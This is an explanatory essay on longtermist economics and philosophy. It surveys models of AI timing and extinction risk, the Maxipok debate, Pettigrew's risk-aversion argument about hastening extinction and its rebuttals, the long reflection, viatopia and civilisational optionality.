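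The 10-million-year figure holds only if waiting itself is safe. If each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the transition safer by more than that. If future people count, ordinary deaths during the delay hardly affect the best timing, but the state risk to humanity as a whole is extremely important.

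### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have studied the same trade-off for technology in general. In Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology has some chance of killing everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, stress that only developing technology is dangerous in this model, so a society that stops is perfectly safe. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer, the best policy is to grow to a certain level and then stop.

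*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that growth isn't bad in itself in Jones's fuller model. Inventors can work on either safety or consumption, so pursuing growth leaves them less time for safety.

In 2024, Jones asked how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In a simplified version with assumed numbers, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk, growth stops when the AI is turned off, and people currently value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year raises all later consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of ending all later life, so it is worth running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

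How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If a dollar loses 1% of its value when people become 1% richer, they should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but has a 33% chance of killing everyone. If it loses 2%, they should stop after four and a half years, when the risk is about 4%. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner would accept far more risk if the AI also reduced ordinary deaths.

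### When growth shortens the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from the opposite assumption, that the danger comes from technologies that already exist. Stopping then leaves humanity exposed for ever.

For example, technology might pass through a stage with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, then one with a 0.5% risk, and then become safe. If each dangerous stage lasts 100 years, the chance of getting through both is 55%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 74%. In year 75, the faster society faces five times the yearly risk of the slower one, so its members could easily conclude that growth was a mistake. A society that stopped in the first stage would face the lowest yearly risk for the next century but would be certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually.

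If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. In this simple model, speeding up all technology equally therefore either raises the chance of lasting survival or leaves it at zero, though it can make the catastrophe happen sooner.

The simple model gives no reason to expect a safe stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up consumption for safety. Its hazard is

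δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. They assume that β is greater than both α and 1, so a society can become safer by spending all of its new wealth on safety, though with diminishing returns.

At first people are poor and spend nothing on safety, so the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to protect, so they start to spend on safety. Eventually the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a curve some economists use for pollution.

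The hazard falls fast enough to allow lasting survival only if an extra dollar's value to people drops by more than 1% when they become 1% richer. The main simulation uses a drop of 1.5%. In that simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

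A faster pace can also add transition risk. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly danger, the total stays the same, because the danger lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly danger, the total doubles. Good safety policy can offset some of this, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates how much, because it assumes one safety measure can cover any number of experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

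In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there is a limit to how fast growth should be if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest rate is never zero.

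### What would overturn the growth result

Speeding up growth can be disastrous if safety measures don't speed up with it. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of time, so protection improves at the same pace however fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting survival. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero.

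The government in the model also chooses the best policy for everyone. Carl Shulman's main criticism, quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that countries don't set existential risk policy collectively. One country can gain an advantage from a dangerous technology while everyone shares the risk, so greater wealth may not lead to enough safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that if people fix a powerful AI's values before they notice that growth is raising the danger, they may never respond to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, but think the policy failures would have to be severe and lasting.

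Aschenbrenner found in the earliest version of the model that a catastrophe may be unavoidable, even with good policy, if a larger economy is much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish quickly.

In the simple model, a higher peak in danger is a stronger reason to cross quickly, provided that humanity is going to cross it anyway. The height of the peak can count against crossing if humanity could instead wait at a low hazard. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that rushing fails if the peak is high enough, as it might be with AGI, and proposes spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the growth rate, which would lower the peak.

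Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technology, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### What decides the timing

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from which risks of delay they include. For people now alive, the main risk is their own death, at about 2.5% a year, while for someone who wants humanity to have a long future, it is mainly extinction from other causes, which could be far less likely in any given year.

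The rule for the second case, which Bostrom credits to a 2021 model by Binder, is to wait as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful transition is greater than the yearly hazard. The table compares this rule with Bostrom's formula for living people. The risk starts at 50%, and the figure in brackets is the risk left at launch.

| What counts, and the yearly hazard of waiting | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
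|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 2.5% | Now (50%) | 9 years (19%) | 4 years (3%) |
| Humanity's survival, 1% | 3 months (50%) | 17 years (9%) | 5 years (1%) |
| Humanity's survival, 0.1% | 170 years (9%) | 38 years (0.9%) | 8 years (0.1%) |

If safety research halves the risk every year, the choice of whose lives count changes the best launch date by only a few years. If research lowers the risk by 1% a year, that choice can change the date by 170 years. But even at this slower rate, someone who cares only about humanity's survival and thinks the background hazard is 1% should launch almost as soon as someone who cares only about people alive now. Two people can therefore agree on ethics and disagree about a pause, or the reverse.

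None of these rates is known. Safety research done before an AI system exists may not help with the system that is eventually built, and the background hazard could rise as less advanced AI spreads.

A slowdown may also delay AI less than it seems to. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the date when AI reaches a given level if a fixed share of growing resources goes to developing it. If progress is proportional to the resources spent on it and total resources double every year, halving the share delays every later level by at most one year. A full year's delay would cut a starting risk of 50% to 25% in the table's last column, but only to 49.5% in its first.

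## Partial losses, and what to aim for besides avoiding catastrophe

The rules for timing superintelligence treat the transition as either a success or a failure. But a transition could succeed and still leave the world permanently somewhat worse than it might have been, for example under a government that is safe, stable and a little oppressive.

### Maxipok and the losses it leaves out

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This rule, which he called Maxipok, treats a future that achieves 60% of what was possible the same as one that achieves all of it, because a 40% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

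Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb. He also wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and less useful if many plausible futures fall in between.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok with a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

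Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected value of the future. If an undamaged future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

To separate the two effects, let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for taking some action, and b for a baseline in which one wastes the opportunity. The action changes expected value by

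(P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. In their example, P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is therefore +0.01 and the trajectory impact −0.05, for a total of −0.04. The government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

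Someone who follows Maxipok looks only at P. That would do no harm if K hardly ever changed, which would be true if nearly all possible futures were either near-worthless or near-best, whatever anyone did. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy.

### Why the future might be all or nothing

One reason to believe the assumption is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving until they were nearly ideal. If he is right, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve perhaps 90%.

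MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator, who might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind. Even without a dictator, people might be unable to undo what earlier generations decided.

Great wealth could make convergence more likely. A person can enjoy only so many houses and meals, so someone with the resources of a galaxy might spend almost all of them on moral aims, even if they cared about those aims only slightly. But some selfish wishes have no such limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect stars. Rivalry can also make wants limitless, since people who each want to be the richest will never have enough. And people who spend their wealth on moral aims may have the wrong aims, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their god.

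Another reason to believe in Dichotomy is that value may have a ceiling, and most civilisations that survive may come close to it. If a hundred billion happy and free people lived in peace, with the Earth a natural paradise, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a society already has a good share of the value any future could have.

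The ceiling would have to be at a convenient height, low enough for most futures to come near it but high enough that the present isn't already there. A ceiling would also make today's choices depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared, because their welfare counts towards the same total. If that total is already vast, nothing we do changes it by much. Over such a small range, even a curve that levels off is nearly a straight line, so people who believe in a ceiling should act much like people who don't.

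MacAskill and Assadi also find it implausible that badness has a limit. Making a solar system full of beings in agony ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, so if goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the worst future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so these assumptions don't support Maxipok.

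The remaining argument is that the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", may be far better than almost any other. If it were a thousand times better than the alternatives, a civilisation that used its resources in any other way would achieve about a thousandth of what it could have.

The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless proves little about what people will make. Almost every arrangement of metal fails to be a car, yet car companies reliably produce cars. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. This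 suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best moments, though they may be unable to imagine it. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

### Divided futures

Even if valorium exists, different groups might divide up space and use it differently. If the group that makes valorium controls 30% of the stars, and the others produce little of value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. The share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and people might be able to change it slightly, for example by giving better moral views more influence when settlement begins.

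This objection is strongest if there are only a few groups. If thousands of groups with unrelated values each took a small share, the total would probably be close to average no matter what any one group did. Futures would then fall into two clusters again, one where nobody survives to settle space and one where the result is about average.

MacAskill and Assadi add that we should be very unsure which picture is right. Someone who gives equal weight to Dichotomy and to a smooth spread of futures should expect a mixture of the two, which contains many futures in the middle. Arguing that Dichotomy should still guide our choices because much more is at stake if it is true leads to a problem like the St Petersburg paradox. If that argument works for a best use that is a thousand times better than the rest, it works even better for one that is ten billion times better, and so on without end.

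Someone could instead defend a focus on catastrophe by claiming that the effects of everything else, including dictatorships and world wars, fade in time. That claim would justify maximising the chance that civilisation survives, which is a narrower aim than Maxipok. It wouldn't support work to stop AI from replacing humanity, for example, because the AI would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. The claim is also false if values and institutions can lock in, as MacAskill and Assadi expect.

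They recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include treaties that lapse unless countries renew them, a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, and institutions that stop any one country or company from controlling advanced AI.

### Are the large lock-ins already catastrophes?

A defender of Maxipok can accept that a divided future is possible but reply that most lock-ins that matter are existential catastrophes. Something powerful enough to change the future's value permanently and predictably, such as a world dictatorship, might usually destroy more than 90% of that value. Maxipok would then cover almost everything worth preventing, and permanent losses as small as 5% would be rare.

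Suppose there is a 20% chance of a lock-in that destroys 95% of the future's value and a 10% chance of one that destroys 20%. The expected losses are 19% and 2%, so the milder lock-in accounts for less than a tenth of the total. If the chances are swapped, the expected losses are 9.5% and 4%, and the milder lock-in accounts for about 30%. Nobody has good estimates of these chances. How easily people can prevent each kind also matters, since a mild lock-in that depends on the wording of one treaty may be much easier to prevent than a dictatorship.

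MacAskill and Assadi test a demanding version of Maxipok, which says that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that achieves, say, 90% of the largest possible overall benefit must also achieve about 88% of the largest possible existential impact. A rule of thumb can be less accurate than that and still be useful, as long as it works better than the other rules people might realistically follow. One advantage of Maxipok is that rival governments could agree on it. The United States and China might both promise not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values a world government should have.

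That is a good defence of using Maxipok when we know nothing more, but it doesn't help in the world-government case, where someone who follows the rule knowingly chooses the worse option.

### Holes of unequal depth

Maxipok also treats all existential catastrophes alike, although a permanent tyranny full of suffering is worse than extinction. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and such a tyranny −1,000. A policy lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, which raises the chance of the good future by 0.8 percentage points and the chance of the tyranny by 0.2.

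The total chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 9.2%, so Maxipok implies adopting the policy. But expected value falls from 90 to 88.8, because the small added chance of tyranny lowers it by 2 and the added chance of a good future raises it by only 0.8. The policy would be worth adopting if the tyranny were no worse than −400.

The formula for existential and trajectory impact misses this loss because it gives every catastrophe the same value. If C is the average value of the future given a catastrophe, the correct version is

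(P_x − P_b)(K_b − C_b) + P_x (K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x)(C_x − C_b)

In the example, the three parts are 0.8, 0 and −2. The last part also shows that people can do good by making catastrophes less terrible, even without making them less likely.

### Pettigrew's argument about risk aversion

If some futures are worse than extinction, a sufficiently cautious person might seem to have a reason to prefer extinction. Pettigrew (2022) develops this argument in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, but presents it in the published abstract as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction.

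The argument replaces expected value with a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, called risk-weighted expected utility. Under this theory, a person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less. The weight of an outcome is

r(chance of a result at least this good) − r(chance of a better result)

where r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is simply p, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If r(p) = p^1.5, a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing is worth about 35, so the person would rather have 36 for certain. Many people would find that degree of caution reasonable.

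Pettigrew considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows the weight each future gets when r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
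| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but it gets only about a fifth of the weight. Suppose a donor can lower or raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, with the chances of the other futures changing in proportion. Lowering it gains about a billion happy years in expected value, but under the weights in the table, raising the chance of extinction is the better choice.

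These results depend heavily on the numbers. If the chance of the miserable future were below about 1 in 24 million, instead of 1 in 10 million, the same cautious donor would want to prevent extinction. So would a donor who thought art, science and other achievements made the happy future three times as good as its happiness alone would make it.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk themselves may have to choose cautiously on behalf of others. In one example, the leader of a roped group of climbers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope and can't consult the rest. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious people when a choice could harm them. Since most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, the moral choice might be a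 cautious one whoever makes it.

### Why the argument doesn't support extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that someone who fears a miserable future should try to prevent that future directly. They suggest working against permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from miserable futures to happy or mediocre ones than to extinction.

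In Pettigrew's model, raising the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion. Any direct effort to prevent that future would be better if it lowered the chance by as much.

Hastening extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that people won't voluntarily stop having children, so real attempts would involve violence and, if they failed, could leave survivors in a poorer and less cooperative world. No one has the option of supporting Pettigrew's charity, which brings about a peaceful end without making anything else worse.

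They also question the duty to adopt other people's caution. They suggest that the leader should turn back because the climbers haven't consented to a serious risk of harm. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how that patient feels about risk in general.

Future people pose a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a couple could have a child now, who might be very happy or very unhappy and would grow up cautious. Or they could wait and have a different child, who would certainly be fairly satisfied but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, they should have made the other choice, judged by that child's attitude to risk, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the other child's favours the gamble.

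Mogensen (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require first working out how good a gamble is for each person, then combining the results. Mogensen argues that no known way of doing this gives acceptable answers when the choice also determines who exists.

Risk-weighted utility also has a strange consequence. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets with a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², this gamble is slightly worse than extinction on both planets. The people on one planet could end their civilisation now, or they could wait and have a 50% chance of also preventing a civilisation from arising on the other planet. Yet the theory gives −2 for ending theirs now and −15.5 for waiting.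 Waiting scores lower because it adds a middle outcome, in which neither planet has a civilisation, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

The part of Pettigrew's argument that still holds is that reducing the risk of extinction can raise the risk of something worse. This matters more the more cautious people are, and it is a reason to combine work on survival with work to prevent permanent misery.

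### The long reflection

If people don't know which futures are best, they could aim for a safe state in which to find out. Ord's plan for humanity, quoted in *What is existential security*, has three phases: reaching existential security, holding a Long Reflection, and achieving our potential. During the Long Reflection, people would work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

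*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces interviews in which MacAskill describes the long reflection as a period when the risk of extinction would be almost zero and society would lock in as little as possible. Perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what matters. He compares this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. He would let AI systems offer arguments but leave the judgements to people. He thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even if there is a right answer.

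As with any delay in settling space, the danger while waiting matters much more than the lost time. A reflection of 10,000 years uses up 1 in 100,000 of a billion-year future. But by Ord's estimate of natural risks, staying on one planet for that long carries a 1% chance of extinction, which is a thousand times the share of the future lost to the delay. MacAskill has also suggested a reflection of a million years, over which the same rate of risk adds up to a 63% chance of extinction. A very long reflection would therefore need better protection against asteroids and volcanoes than we have now, as well as against weapons.

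Reaching such a state could also require irreversible steps. If new technologies are as dangerous as Bostrom's urn analogy suggests, security might depend on worldwide surveillance, which people would have to accept before the reflection began. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, or use it to discover the best future.

### Hanson's criticism

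In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) objects that irreversible change is normal. Within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For instance, nobody decided to reorganise the world around cars, but undoing that now would be very hard.

Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson writes that coordination on this scale would deserve the name "world government". People would get used to a static world of debate and might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent that, and the regime might last forever.

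A veto can be a serious obstacle. If 50 countries must all agree to end the reflection, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is about 0.5%. But letting any country leave on its own creates the opposite problem. If each has a 1% chance per century of leaving to settle the stars, the chance that nobody leaves is only 61% in the first century and less than 1% over 1,000 years.

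Some readers replied that the alternatives could be worse, including destruction by AI, and that people lived in nearly static societies for most of history. Another reader suspected that the dispute is really about values, because Hanson doesn't want to hold the future to present human values. Hanson replied that he does have values, and that he would prefer an unregulated world of digital minds to an eternal reflection. He also doubted that rules made after a long reflection would improve later ages.

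*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a ban on settling space would eventually limit resources and growth. If the ban never ended, the result would resemble Bostrom's permanent stagnation.

A reflection could therefore fail by breaking down too early or by never ending. Suppose it has a constant yearly chance g of reaching a good conclusion, b of breaking down and h of hardening into a permanent regime. The chance that it ends well is

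g / (g + b + h)

If g is 1 in 1,000 and both b and h are 1 in 10,000, the chance of a good ending is 83%. Suppose stricter enforcement cuts the chance of a breakdown to 1 in 50,000 a year but raises the chance of hardening to 1 in 2,000. The chance of a good ending then falls to 66%, even though the reflection is more stable.

Hanson's criticism is strongest against a period of reflection that would stop all irreversible change. A ban on a few steps, such as claiming other star systems or handing over government to machines, would need much less control. Hanson allows that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But a narrow ban lets everything else keep changing, so by the time people reached a conclusion, they might no longer be able to act on it.

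### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a more general aim. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a viatopia as a halfway stage at which a society is on track to become nearly as good as possible, even if nobody yet knows what that would involve. The long reflection is one possible example. MacAskill compares a society aiming for viatopia to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

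He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found such designs appalling. Others would solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks that approach can't settle the large choices about superintelligence, such as whether to speed it up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

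The essay gives a provisional list of what a viatopia might need. Some items, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk, would be useful for almost any aim. Others, such as open debate in which better arguments tend to win, would help people choose well.

The list also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making viatopian structures hard to overturn, two goals that can conflict. A constitution that protects open debate must be strong enough to resist a would-be dictator, but if it is too hard to change, nobody can fix its mistakes. One solution is to protect the ability to revise the rules more firmly than any particular rule, as constitutions do when they make elections harder to abolish than ordinary laws. But somebody still has to decide which changes would destroy that ability, and they could use this power to block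 changes they merely dislike.

The definition also makes a viatopia hard to recognise. Whether a society is on track depends on where it would end up, and a rich, peaceful society could be heading for a bad outcome. In viability theory's terms, it might be in a shelter, a glade or even the abyss. MacAskill's list describes conditions that probably help, but meeting them doesn't prove that a society is on track.

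*Why Viatopia is Important* suggests preparing several detailed paths, which would give people a reason to pause and debate instead of adopting the first plan available. That could help prevent an early lock-in, provided the supporters of each path don't race to lock in their own.

### Civilisational optionality

In a 2026 essay for Long Now, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, Indy Johar proposes preserving and expanding "civilizational optionality", meaning a civilisation's freedom to respond to shocks, including unforeseen ones. He contrasts this with longtermism, which he thinks is often satisfied if civilisation merely continues. Civilisation could continue in this sense if a small elite preserved its technology and archives while most other ways of living disappeared.

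Johar worries about a chain of losses in which failures of water or food supplies raise prices, hurting the poor most. Inequality then weakens trust in governments, and frightened states start to compete for supplies. Each crisis makes the next harder to deal with. He therefore wants to judge investments partly by how many future possibilities they open and how likely they are to prevent irreversible collapse. His examples include cooling a city by about 7.5°C and jointly managing the rivers that flow from the Himalayas, where a failure could contribute to conflict between nuclear powers.

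The essay treats the loss of future options as an effectively infinite harm, since nobody can count the futures it rules out. This makes it impossible to compare choices by the harm they do, because almost any important choice rules out countless futures. For example, building a city on a plain and leaving the plain empty would both count as infinite losses.

Counting possibilities also leaves out how good they are. Suppose a society can reach one future worth 100 and another worth 60, and a new technology adds a third worth −1,000. If a wise and united society always chose the best, the extra option would do no harm. But if there is a 5% chance that someone brings about the third future, and society otherwise gets the best one, the expected value falls from 100 to 45. Closing off that future would then be worth 55, even though it leaves fewer possibilities. Eradicating smallpox likewise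 closed off a possibility that few people would want back.

Johar recognises the other difficulty, that an institution powerful enough to protect the future might close off future options. He proposes that any such institution should regularly question its aims, listen to dissent, and avoid irreversible commitments unless they are needed to prevent a collapse. It should also be possible to change or dissolve the institution. The exception for preventing collapse is necessary, but a government that wanted to stay in power would invoke it.

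Expiry dates can limit that danger, but they also weaken protection. If a ban on claiming other star systems lapses every 20 years unless countries renew it, and each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the ban has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. A ban that continues until countries vote to end it will probably last longer, even if it is a mistake.
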